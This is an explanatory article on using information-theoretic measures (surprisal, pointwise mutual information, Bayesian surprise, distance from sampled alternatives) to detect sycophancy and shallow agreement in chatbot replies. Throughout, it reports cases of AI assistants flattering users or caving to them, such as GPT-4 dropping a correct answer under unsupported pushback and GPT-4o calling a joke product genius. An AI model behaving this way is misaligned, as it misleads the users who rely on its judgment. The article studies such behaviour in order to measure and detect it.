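# Information gain of a response over its prompt as a signal of sycophancy and shallow agreement

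## Sycophancy, shallow agreement and the idea of measuring what a reply adds

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence warrants. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude from language models, partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. In their analysis of 15,000 pairs of replies that human raters had compared, a match with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply the rater preferred.

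A sycophantic reply often seems to repeat what the user said in a warmer tone. In one test, Sharma and colleagues credited famous poems to the wrong poets and asked for an analysis. Assistants often accepted the wrong poet even though they could name the right one when asked directly. Behaviour like this suggests a simple test, which is to measure how much a reply adds to its prompt (the user's message and its context) and suspect sycophancy when it adds little. The term "information gain" covers several rather different measures of what a reply adds.

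### Agreement without grounds

Shallow agreement is agreement in which the model gives no grounds of its own, whether or not the user is right. It often accompanies sycophancy, but either can occur without the other. For example, if a user writes that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020 and asks whether that is correct, a reply of "Yes" is shallow agreement. It isn't sycophantic, because the statement is true and the reply doesn't flatter the user.

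Sharma and colleagues recorded an exchange about the same fact with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. After GPT-4 correctly named China, the user said, without giving a reason, that this didn't seem right and asked whether it was sure. GPT-4 apologised, cited data from the FAO (the United Nations' food and agriculture agency) and named India instead. The reply was sycophantic even though it added a new country and an appeal to a reputable source, neither of which was in the user's objection.

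A model that would also have answered "Yes" had the user said India can fairly be called sycophantic, even when the user happens to be right. Sycophancy is a tendency, so a single reply may not show whether a model has it. Researchers usually use a counterfactual test, asking the same question with only the user's stated opinion changed and comparing the replies.

Sycophancy doesn't require a factual error either. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a rule with three necessary conditions. The user must express a belief, preference or self-image; the model must shift towards it; and the shift must damage what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined or a relevant alternative unmentioned. Under this rule, warmth and genuine agreement aren't sycophantic, and a bare "Yes" to a true statement normally isn't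 either. Ungrounded praise for a bad plan is sycophantic even if every sentence in it is literally true. Users and experts disagree about exactly what counts as sycophancy, but most would accept that agreement alone isn't enough.

### The GPT-4o update, and sycophancy in 2026

The word "sycophancy" became familiar outside research after OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. By Sunday the 27th, staff could see a problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable". Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company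 believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns.

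*7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a GPT-4o reply that a user had posted on Reddit. Asked about a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke present, GPT-4o called it genius, "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and praised the planning of production, safety and marketing. The reply echoes the user by repeating their product names with approval, but much of its flattery consists of reasons, including an explanation of the current cultural moment and why the product suits it.

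Sycophancy remains common in the models of 2026, though its frequency depends heavily on how hard the user pushes. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) put eight current models through 390 conversations in which a simulated user presses for agreement over five messages. The models failed between 26% and 64% of them, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers drafted each scenario twice and preferred the draft on which a test model had failed. Instructions also change the rates considerably. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut the failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra from 27% to 3%, although most of the eight then became noticeably colder towards users who had shared something painful.

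Sycophancy looks milder in everyday use. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, applied an automatic classifier to roughly 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier marked 9% of all the conversations as sycophantic, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't. The classifier was itself a Claude model and will have made mistakes, so the differences between topics are probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

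People approve of others' behavior less readily than language models do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models, mostly from the GPT-4o generation, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

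It's unclear whether sycophancy is declining. In a stress test built on conversations where older models had given way, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship advice from Claude Opus 4.7 as from its predecessor. But in November 2026, Губайловский reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on a Stanford study that tested 20 models released since mid-2024 for 50 well-known quirks of language models. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

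### Surprisal, entropy and the bit

To measure what a reply adds, one needs a unit, and information theory supplies it by tying information to unpredictability. If an event has probability p, its surprisal is

surprisal = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so news that it did carries 1 bit. News that a two-headed coin landed heads carries 0 bits, since nobody could have expected anything else. With a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32. Each extra bit corresponds to a halving of the probability.

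Entropy is the average surprisal of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It measures how unpredictable a source is overall, whereas surprisal measures how unexpected a single event is. For the bent coin, entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for the fair coin.

The same arithmetic works for text because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) After "the capital of France is", a model might assign "Paris" a probability of 0.97, which is a surprisal of about 0.04 bits. After "my neighbour works as a", it might assign "teacher" a probability of 1 in 16, or 4 bits, and "falconer" 1 in 16,384, or 14 bits. The surprisal of a whole reply is the sum of the surprisals of its words, each calculated given the words before it. This total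 grows with the length of the reply, so researchers often divide by length to correct for it.

The model that supplies the probabilities is called the scoring model. It need not be the model that wrote the reply. Different scoring models will give different numbers, so a text has no single surprisal value.

Conditional surprisal is the surprisal of a reply when the scoring model is given the user's prompt first. If the user has just announced a plan to become a falconer, the surprisal of "falconer" in the reply may drop from 14 bits to 2, because the prompt has made the word likely. The same happens to every phrase the reply repeats from the user. An echo, meaning a reply that repeats or paraphrases its prompt, therefore has low conditional surprisal, and this is the whole mechanical basis for hoping that the measure could detect sycophancy.

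### Detectors and AUROC

A detector takes a reply and returns a score, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion. To get a yes or no, one picks a threshold and flags every reply that scores above it. Detectors differ in the inputs they use. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, give their detector only the reply, on the grounds that an outside auditor often has nothing else. Computing conditional surprisal also requires the prompt.

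Researchers commonly grade a detector by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen sycophantic reply a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. A result well below 50% means that the score does distinguish the two kinds of reply, but sycophantic replies tend to score lower.

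Suppose a detector gives higher sycophancy scores to replies with lower surprisal per word. Three sycophantic replies have 2.1, 2.6 and 3.9 bits per word, and four honest ones have 2.4, 3.1, 3.5 and 4.2. The sycophantic reply has the lower figure in 8 of the 12 possible pairs of one sycophantic and one honest reply, so the AUROC is 8/12, or 67%. The detector does better than chance, which would give 50%, although no threshold fully separates the two groups.

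### A strong and a weak hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis is that some threshold of information gain separates sycophantic replies, which fall below it, from all others, with an AUROC close to 100%. This can't hold without exception, because a detector built on it would flag the harmless "Yes" about China and could easily miss the apology that named India. The hypothesis could still be mostly right if such cases are rare.

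The weak form says only that low information gain raises the odds. Put exactly, low-gain replies make up a larger share of sycophantic replies than of other replies:

P(low gain | sycophantic) ÷ P(low gain | not sycophantic) > 1

The usefulness of low gain as a signal depends on the size of the ratio and on how common sycophancy is. Suppose the base rate is Anthropic's 9%, and that 60% of sycophantic replies and 30% of the others have low gain (these two percentages are invented). The ratio is then 2, so low gain raises the odds that a reply is sycophantic from 9 to 91 to 18 to 91, and about one flagged reply in six would be sycophantic. That is too weak to establish that a particular reply is sycophantic, but it might help someone decide which conversations to read first, or notice that a new version of a model has shifted across a million chats.

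Both forms are appealing in practice because computing a surprisal requires no answer key or human labels. Often there is no answer key, for example when a user asks whether to forgive a sister. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ELEPHANT* that earlier work measured sycophancy as agreement with stated beliefs that researchers could check against a ground truth, which misses cases where a model bolsters someone's self-image.

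Sycophancy labels take a lot of work to collect, and people disagree about them. When Pulipaka and colleagues had people grade conversations for sycophancy on a four-point scale, agreement between graders was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jiang and colleagues avoided human graders by asking each model the same neutral question 30 times, then another 30 times with a contrary preference attached, but they had to repeat this for hundreds of topics per model. A scoring model needs one pass over one reply, and its output, unlike the thumbs-up data that misled OpenAI, doesn't depend on whether the user enjoyed reading the reply.

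If the strong form held, developers could screen every reply automatically or train models against the score. The weak form is a more modest claim, so it is harder to refute.

### Predictable text and information about the world

The discussion so far has concerned how predictable words are, but users want information about the world from an adviser, and bits of text measure that only indirectly. Suppose a patient asks a pathologist whether a growth is malignant, and the pathologist answers "No." A one-word answer to a yes-or-no question carries little surprisal, perhaps a single bit, yet it may settle the patient's most important question of the year. Conversely, a string of random letters has very high surprisal but informs nobody.

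The two quantities agree in one important case. If an adviser approves of every plan, its approval has probability 1 and carries 0 bits, and the user learns nothing about the plan from it. The hypothesis looks obvious in this case, but the 0 bits apply only to the verdict, not to the rest of the reply. An adviser that calls every plan brilliant, each time with fresh metaphors and a new theory of the market, produces text that a scoring model will find hard to predict, even though the verdict still carries no information. Measuring how informative the verdict is requires knowing how often the adviser would approve of a bad plan, which can't be determined from a single reply.

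## Four ways to measure the information a reply adds

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want to quit their job and open a café, that they have four months' savings, and that they'd like an opinion. Here are four replies it might give:

- a stock phrase: "Great idea!"
- an echo: "So you'd leave your job and open a café, with four months of savings behind you."
- a warning: "Four months may be too short, because many new cafés lose money for longer than that."
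- lavish praise: "Genius! Cafés are the new cathedrals, and someone with your instincts will have queues outside by spring."

If low information gain is a sign of sycophancy or shallow agreement, a good measure should put the warning clearly above the other three.

### Conditional surprisal and pointwise mutual information

In symbols, the conditional surprisal of a reply r to a prompt x is

conditional surprisal = −log₂ p(r | x)

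To compute it, one feeds the prompt and the reply to a scoring model and adds up the surprisals of the reply's tokens. The scoring model doesn't have to generate any text. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) scored ready-made answers this way and kept the spacing and format consistent, because "Paris" and "PARIS" are different strings with different probabilities.

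Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares p(r | x) with the probability that the scoring model assigns to the reply when it hasn't been shown the prompt:

PMI = log₂ p(r | x) − log₂ p(r)

Computing the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a prompt and a reply takes two passes over the reply, one with the prompt in front and one without. Each bit of PMI means the prompt doubles the reply's probability. A PMI of 0 means the prompt makes no difference, and a negative PMI means it makes the reply less likely.

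A simple identity connects the two measures. Take the reply's unconditional surprisal, −log₂ p(r), then add and subtract log₂ p(r | x):

−log₂ p(r) = [log₂ p(r | x) − log₂ p(r)] + [−log₂ p(r | x)]

The left-hand bracket is PMI and the right-hand one is conditional surprisal, so

unconditional surprisal = PMI + conditional surprisal

PMI measures the information in the reply that is predictable from the prompt, and conditional surprisal measures the rest. A high PMI therefore indicates overlap with the prompt rather than new material.

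PMI is also symmetric. It equals log₂ p(x | r) − log₂ p(x), so the reply gives as much information about the prompt as the prompt gives about the reply. Someone who saw only the echo could reconstruct most of the user's plan, while someone who saw only "Great idea!" could infer very little about it. Averaging PMI over many prompts and replies gives mutual information, which *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses to quantify how much of the association between prompts and replies a model captures.

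Here are some invented figures for the café replies, in bits:

| Reply | Tokens | Unconditional surprisal | Conditional surprisal | PMI | Conditional surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Echo | 20 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Warning | 18 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Lavish praise | 24 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 2.5 |

A threshold of 20 bits on conditional surprisal flags the stock phrase and the echo but not the warning, as the hypothesis predicts. PMI distinguishes the two flagged replies. The prompt makes the echo about 35 trillion times more likely (2⁴⁵) but "Great idea!" only 16 times more likely (2⁴), so a very high PMI suggests an echo and a very low one suggests a stock phrase.

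Neither measure detects the lavish praise. Its conditional surprisal is the highest of the four replies because its mentions of cathedrals and queues by spring are hard to predict from what the user wrote. Its PMI is only 5 bits above the warning's, and the order could easily have reversed if the warning had repeated one more detail of the plan.

A detector may need separate checks for stock phrases and echoes, because they fail to add information in different ways. Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023), in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, call a reply generic if it would fit many other conversations equally well. One can test this by comparing the reply's probability after its actual prompt with its probability after other, randomly chosen prompts. They call a reply repetitive if it repeats what the user said. In their example, a user mentions that *Pulp Fiction* came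 out in 1994, and the chatbot asks whether they knew that the movie was released in 1994. String matching can catch a verbatim repeat, but catching a paraphrase requires comparing meaning. One could also count the new claims in a reply, which doesn't require probabilities.

### Mutual information as a cure for bland replies

Ten years ago, people often complained that chatbots were bland. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on film subtitles and found that four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. When they asked a similar model how old it was, "I don't know" scored higher than "Twenty-five". They blamed the usual rule of picking the reply with the highest p(r | x), which favors phrases that suit almost any message.

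They proposed maximising mutual information instead, by choosing the reply with the highest value of

log p(r | x) − λ log p(r)

The weight λ sets how heavily the new rule penalizes common sentences. The new rule is the same as the old one at λ = 0 and is PMI at λ = 1. The researchers trained their models in the ordinary way and applied the new rule only when generating replies.

In practice the penalty fell on fluent sentences as well as stock ones, and some of the output became ungrammatical. They responded by penalising only the first few words, and they added a term for length. They also tried a second version, which uses Bayes' theorem to replace log p(r) with log p(r | x) + log p(x) − log p(x | r). Since log p(x) is the same for every candidate, it drops out, leaving

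(1 − λ) log p(r | x) + λ log p(x | r)

This version generates a long list of candidates by the old rule, then reranks them partly by how well each reply predicts the user's message. On Twitter conversations, it raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges who were told to favour replies specific to the message preferred its replies to the baseline's by an average of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14).

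The old rule picks "Great idea!" from the café replies because it has the lowest conditional surprisal. Once λ exceeds 0.18, the echo scores higher. At λ = 1 the echo leads by a wide margin, and even the lavish praise scores above the warning. The objective works well against stock phrases, but it does so by rewarding overlap with the prompt, and an echo overlaps with the prompt more than any other reply. In one of the samples that Li and colleagues printed, the message accuses a man of being behind a scheme to crash a network. The old rule produced "I don't know what you are talking about", and the new one produced "Yes, he is, isn't he?", which is more specific but is also shallow agreement.

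Current methods for generating text still use the same subtraction. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to steer a model away from generic words, and calls the result the "information gain" that the recent context provides. Here the gain is what the context reveals about the next word. What a reply adds to its prompt is the other half of the identity, so it helps to check which of the two a paper means.

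### Length, wording and the baseline

Totals grow with length, so a threshold on the total mostly flags short replies. "Great idea!" has the lowest total in the table largely because it is three tokens long. Dividing by length gives the echo the lowest score, at 0.75 bits per token, but it also gives the lavish praise the same score as the warning.

Averaging over tokens can also give a good reply a low score. Suppose the chatbot restates the plan before giving its warning, as a careful adviser might. If each part has the same number of bits as it would alone, the combined reply has 60 bits over 38 tokens, or about 1.6 bits per token. It then scores below "Great idea!", although it contains the whole warning.

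The best correction depends on the task. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of scoring the options when the largest GPT-3 model answered multiple-choice questions. On a test of cause and effect, the model got 85% right with total probability, 83% with per-token averages and 89% with a form of PMI. On a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the figures were 58%, 77% and 54%. PMI did best on the first test and worst on the second, so anyone using these scores to detect sycophancy will have to find out which correction suits that task.

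The title of that paper refers to a further problem, which is that a language model assigns probability to exact strings, so different wordings of the same idea compete for it. In the paper's example, someone wants to submerge himself in water and the right option is "whirlpool bath", but the model has given much of the available probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Similarly, if a chatbot approves of the café plan with probability 1/4 and has 64 equally likely ways of expressing approval, each has a surprisal of 8 bits. Only 2 of those bits concern the approval, and the other 6 concern the choice of words. An echo that avoids the user's vocabulary ("You'd give up employment to launch a coffee house") will also score as partly new.

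Scoring only a reply's verdict removes most of the variation in wording, but it also leaves out any reasons the reply gave. Katz did this by measuring the surprisal of each number on a rating scale, such as 1 to 5, instead of scoring free text.

One difficulty with PMI is estimating p(r), the probability of the reply without the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates "vary wildly", partly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 weren't trained to assign probabilities to excerpts with nothing before them. Their baseline was instead the probability of the text after a short neutral lead-in. For options that complete "The bar closed because", they measured each option's probability after "because" alone.

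For chatbot replies, the equivalent lead-in might be "The assistant gave this advice:". Suppose it raises the baseline probability of "Great idea!" from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128. The reply's unconditional surprisal then falls from 10 bits to 7, and its PMI falls from 4 bits to 1, even though the conversation is the same. PMI figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same baseline.

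Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, measured how much a poor baseline reduces the accuracy of PMI estimates. They asked language models to estimate PMI on three datasets where human annotations supply the true values. On word associations, their method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true values, which rose to 0.88 when they substituted the true base rates. On emotion labels, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.65. The substitution made essentially no difference on the third dataset, where base rates account for little of the variation in PMI.

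They also found a case in which a score based on token probabilities usually ranked generic summaries above specific ones. A teacher had written a short summary of what each of 100 programming students understood, and the researchers paired each one with a generic summary that could have described anybody. They then used a small open model to measure how much each summary raised the probability of code the student had written. The teacher's summary raised it more in only 27% of comparisons using the code it was based on, and in 18% using later code. Chance would give 50%. Woodrow and Piech's own method, which asks a larger model to state its probabilities in words, favoured the teacher's summary in 88% and 74% of comparisons. The result shows that a plausible formula can systematically favour generic text, but not that token probabilities are always inferior, since the two methods used different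 models.

### The choice of scoring model

Every figure so far depends on the scoring model, and in principle this choice can produce any result. In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, Cotterell (2026) makes this point about the psycholinguistic theory that words with higher surprisal are harder to read. For any pattern of reading difficulty, one can build a language model that gives each word a probability proportional to e^(−difficulty). Under mild conditions this is a valid language model, and in any given context its surprisal equals the difficulty plus a constant. The theory therefore rules out no pattern of reading difficulty until someone specifies the language model and justifies that choice without using the reading data.

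The same construction works for honesty as well as difficulty. For any ranking of replies to a prompt from most to least sycophantic, some scoring model assigns surprisals that reproduce the ranking. The claim that low surprisal indicates sycophancy therefore becomes testable only once its proponent has committed to one scoring model. Trying several models and reporting the best one would weaken the test.

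The most capable model available isn't a safe default either. Cotterell reviews evidence that as models get larger and better at predicting text, their predictions of human reading times improve up to a point and then get worse. If surprisal is meant to reflect what a reply adds for a human user, a very strong scoring model may be the wrong stand-in for that user, because it can predict facts and arguments the user has never come across.

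Models tuned to please assign flattery a high probability. Suppose that the figures in the table came from a model without such tuning, and that a heavily tuned one gives the lavish praise 35 bits and the warning 70. A threshold of 40 bits would then flag the praise, the echo and the stock phrase and pass only the warning, as expected under the hypothesis. A sycophantic scoring model might therefore be better at detecting sycophancy. But it would also flag well-deserved praise for a good plan, which is just as predictable to a model that praises everything. Low surprisal would show that the reply is typical of a flattering chatbot, and one would still have to find out whether the plan was any good.

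### Bayesian surprise

Surprisal and PMI are properties of text. Bayesian surprise is about beliefs: it measures how far a reply moves an observer's opinion of the world. Let h range over the hypotheses that the observer is considering, with prior probabilities p(h) before the reply and posterior probabilities p(h | r) after it. Then

Bayesian surprise = KL(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ p(h | r) log₂ [p(h | r) / p(h)]

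where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the reply changes nothing and positive otherwise.

The measure comes from research on vision. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi (2006) wanted to predict where people look when they watch video. Earlier methods detected improbable parts of the picture, but Itti and Baldi argued that improbability is the wrong criterion. An event that is equally improbable under every hypothesis the observer is considering gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another, so it isn't surprising in their sense.

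Television static is their best-known example. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) explains that when static first appears, it has high surprisal and also changes what the viewer believes, since it signals a fault. A minute later, each frame is still an unpredictable random pattern, so its surprisal remains very high. But the viewer already knows that the set is broken, so the Bayesian surprise has fallen to almost nothing.

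Itti and Baldi tested the idea by tracking the eyes of eight people as they watched 50 clips of street scenes, television and video games. Of roughly 10,000 gaze shifts, 72% went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise, and the share rose to 84% for shifts on which all four viewers of a clip agreed. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best of the six measures they compared. Their calculation used simple visual features such as colour and motion, so the experiment supports the general idea but gives little evidence about how people respond to advice.

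For the café, let the hypothesis be that four months' savings will be enough, and suppose that the user gives it a probability of 50%. If the warning lowers that to 20%, the Bayesian surprise is

0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

If the lavish praise instead persuades the user that the chance is 80%, the Bayesian surprise is again 0.28 bits. It measures how far beliefs move, whether or not they move towards the truth. For an observer who knows that this chatbot praises every plan, it is 0. Whether Bayesian surprise detects flattery therefore depends on the choice of observer, just as surprisal depends on the choice of scoring model.

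An exact relation connects the two quantities. By Bayes' theorem, log₂ [p(h | r) / p(h)] equals log₂ p(r | h) − log₂ p(r). Averaging both sides over the posterior and rearranging gives

−log₂ p(r) = Bayesian surprise + average of −log₂ p(r | h)

Surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and how unpredictable the words remain after the observer updates their beliefs. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* states this in general form, and Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, apply it to sentences that mislead the reader about their grammar. Neither term can be negative, so Bayesian surprise never exceeds surprisal, but one can rise while the other falls. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" lead to similar beliefs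 about the sentence's structure, but their last words have very different surprisals.

The same relation holds when every term is conditioned on the prompt. If the scoring model's probabilities match the user's expectations, the warning's 45 bits of conditional surprisal divide into 0.28 bits of changed belief about the savings and 44.72 bits of everything else, mostly wording. The part that matters to the user is about 0.6% of the total, so even a large difference in surprisal between two replies may be unrelated to what they reveal about the café.

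This is consistent with a well-known result by the psycholinguist Roger Levy. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) gives a version of it, in which a word's surprisal equals the KL divergence between a reader's beliefs about the sentence before and after the word. If every hypothesis specifies the exact words to come, the only hypotheses that remain possible after a word are those that predicted it with certainty. The last term in the relation is then 0, so surprisal equals Bayesian surprise. A user's hypotheses about a café don't specify the wording of the advice, so for them the two quantities differ.

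Measuring a real user's beliefs before and after each reply would be laborious, but a language model can stand in as the observer. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, used this approach to find surprising results in scientific data. They asked GPT-4o several times whether a hypothesis was true, showed it the experimental evidence, and asked again the same number of times. With n questions in each round, k "true" answers before and m after, they represented the model's beliefs by two Beta distributions (a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability):

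prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

posterior = Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m)

Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between the model's prior and posterior beliefs. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, domain experts were also surprised by about two-thirds of the findings that had surprised the model.

One could adapt the method to advice by replacing the evidence with the chatbot's reply. Suppose the observer answers "yes, four months is enough" 5 times out of 10 before the warning and 2 times out of 10 after it. The method gives 0.79 bits, which isn't comparable with the earlier 0.28 because it concerns beliefs about a probability. If the observer answers "yes" 5 times out of 10 both before and after, the result is still 0.12 bits, because the formula treats the second round as fresh evidence, which makes the observer more certain of the same view. Agarwal and colleagues avoided counting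 such cases by requiring the average belief to cross 50% before they called a finding surprising. With chatbot replies, that rule would miss a warning that cut the user's confidence from 95% to 60%.

Bayesian surprise has another problem when the observer is already confident. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that as data accumulate, new observations move a Bayesian observer less and less, until the observer becomes "stubborn" and may overlook rare but important anomalies. Similarly, the warning might barely shift the view of a user who has made up their mind about the café, and Bayesian surprise would then rate good advice as uninformative.

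### Distance from plausible alternatives

The last of the four measures compares the reply with other things the chatbot could have said. Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023), in *Information Value*, define the information value of a reply as its distance from a set of plausible alternatives:

information value = d(r, Aₓ)

Here Aₓ is a set of 10 to 100 alternative replies to the prompt x, sampled from a language model, and d is a measure of distance. The result is the mean distance from the actual reply to these alternatives, or the minimum distance if being close to any one alternative is enough to make a reply predictable.

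The distance can be lexical (the share of short word sequences that differ), syntactic (the same for sequences of parts of speech) or semantic. Semantic distance uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A paraphrase of a likely reply can have a high lexical distance and a low semantic one. Measuring the two separately is an advantage over surprisal, which combines differences in wording and meaning in one total.

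In tests on transcribed phone conversations, semantic information value had a correlation of −0.70 with people's ratings of how plausible a line was as the next turn, compared with −0.51 for surprisal. (The correlations are negative because unexpected lines seem less plausible.) On sentences from Wikipedia, surprisal did much better, at −0.56 compared with −0.23 for semantic information value. These figures are for the best-performing variant of each measure, so they probably overstate how well both perform. Most of the lines people rated in the phone tests were random turns from other conversations, which are much easier to spot than a sycophantic reply.

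*Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing* (Giulianelli, Opedal and Cotterell, 2024) shows that surprisal and information value are versions of the same calculation. To compute either one, you sample continuations from a model, score each against the actual text and average the scores. For surprisal, a continuation scores 1 if it begins with exactly the actual text and 0 otherwise, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of the average. Information value replaces the exact match with a graded distance.

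With the figures in the table, "Great idea!" would turn up about once in 64 samples, but the exact warning only once in 35 trillion. Sampling is therefore impractical for estimating the surprisal of a long reply, so one multiplies token probabilities instead. But a hundred samples might well include several warnings about money, which is enough to estimate a semantic distance.

Of the four measures, this one may be the most likely to treat the lavish praise as just another compliment, if the embeddings place new cathedrals close to "Great idea!". Suppose the distance is 0 between two replies with the same verdict and 1 between replies with opposite verdicts. If nine out of ten alternatives sampled from the model favour the café, both kinds of praise have a mean distance of 0.1 and the warning has 0.9. If a more cautious model produces warnings in nine samples out of ten, the figures are reversed,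 and flattery appears to be the informative reply. Using the minimum distance instead of the mean doesn't help, because in both cases every reply shares its verdict with at least one alternative and so scores 0.

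## What a reply can tell the user when the adviser always agrees

The strongest theoretical reason to connect sycophancy with low information concerns the fact the user is asking about, rather than the wording of the reply. Call that fact T. For the café, T is whether the plan is good. Let K be whatever the adviser knows that bears on T, and let X and R be the prompt and the reply, in capitals because they vary from one conversation to the next. What the reply reveals about the fact, to someone who already knows the prompt, is the conditional mutual information:

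I(T; R | X) = average of log₂ [p(r | x, t) / p(r | x)]

The average is over all the conversations the adviser might have. The ratio is the chance of this reply to the prompt when the fact is t, divided by the overall chance of the same reply to the same prompt.

Now suppose the adviser looks only at the user's opinion and makes no use of K. It may vary its phrasing at random. Two users who send the same prompt then have the same chance of getting any given reply, even if one has a good plan and the other a bad one. So p(r | x, t) equals p(r | x), every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and

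I(T; R | X) = 0

A rational user who knows how this adviser works learns nothing about the plan, however long or inventive the reply is.

Without the condition on X, a reply that only repeats the user's opinion would count as informative. Suppose that good and bad plans are equally common, that users judge their own plans correctly 70% of the time, and that the adviser always agrees with them. A friend who sees only the reply gains 0.12 bits of information about whether the plan is good, because the reply reveals the user's opinion. The user already had that opinion, so the reply gives them no new information about the plan.

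### The same "yes" from different advisers

Suppose a user thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and asks an adviser who approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. This adviser says "yes" 55% of the time overall. By Bayes' theorem, a "yes" raises the user's belief that the plan is good to 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82, and a "no" lowers it to 0.05 / 0.45, or 0.11. The Bayesian surprise is 0.32 bits for "yes" and 0.50 for "no". Weighting these by how often each occurs gives the mutual information:

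0.55 × 0.32 + 0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 0.40 bits

The table compares this adviser with two others, one who approves everything and one who approves 55% of plans at random.

| Adviser | Approves good plans | Approves bad plans | Surprisal of "yes" (bits) | Belief after "yes" | Information about the plan (bits per verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Yes-man | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
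| Random | 55% | 55% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0 |

All three advisers can give the same user the same "yes", but it is good evidence about the plan from the first and worthless from the other two. This is because they follow different policies, where a policy is the rule that links what an adviser knows and hears to what it replies. Knowing how often an adviser approves isn't enough to judge its "yes". The random adviser's verdicts are exactly as unpredictable as the discerning adviser's, but they don't depend on the plan.

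A single reply doesn't reveal whether an adviser always agrees, so the user has to look at the adviser's verdicts on plans whose quality is already known. Similarly, *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers how a layperson could decide which of two disagreeing human experts to trust, and suggests that their track records may be the best evidence available.

Goldman also shows that an adviser needn't always agree for its agreement to be worthless. He was concerned with gurus and their followers, and asked how much a second person's belief adds to the first's. Applied to a user who likes a plan, the answer depends on this ratio:

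P(adviser agrees | user likes the plan, plan is good) ÷ P(adviser agrees | user likes the plan, plan is bad)

If an adviser is as likely to agree with a bad plan as with a good one, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the agreement tells the user nothing about the plan. This holds whether both probabilities are 100%, 80% or 40%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A chatbot that objects to one plan in five at random is therefore no more useful than one that never objects, although its objections would look independent and each would have a surprisal of 2.32 bits.

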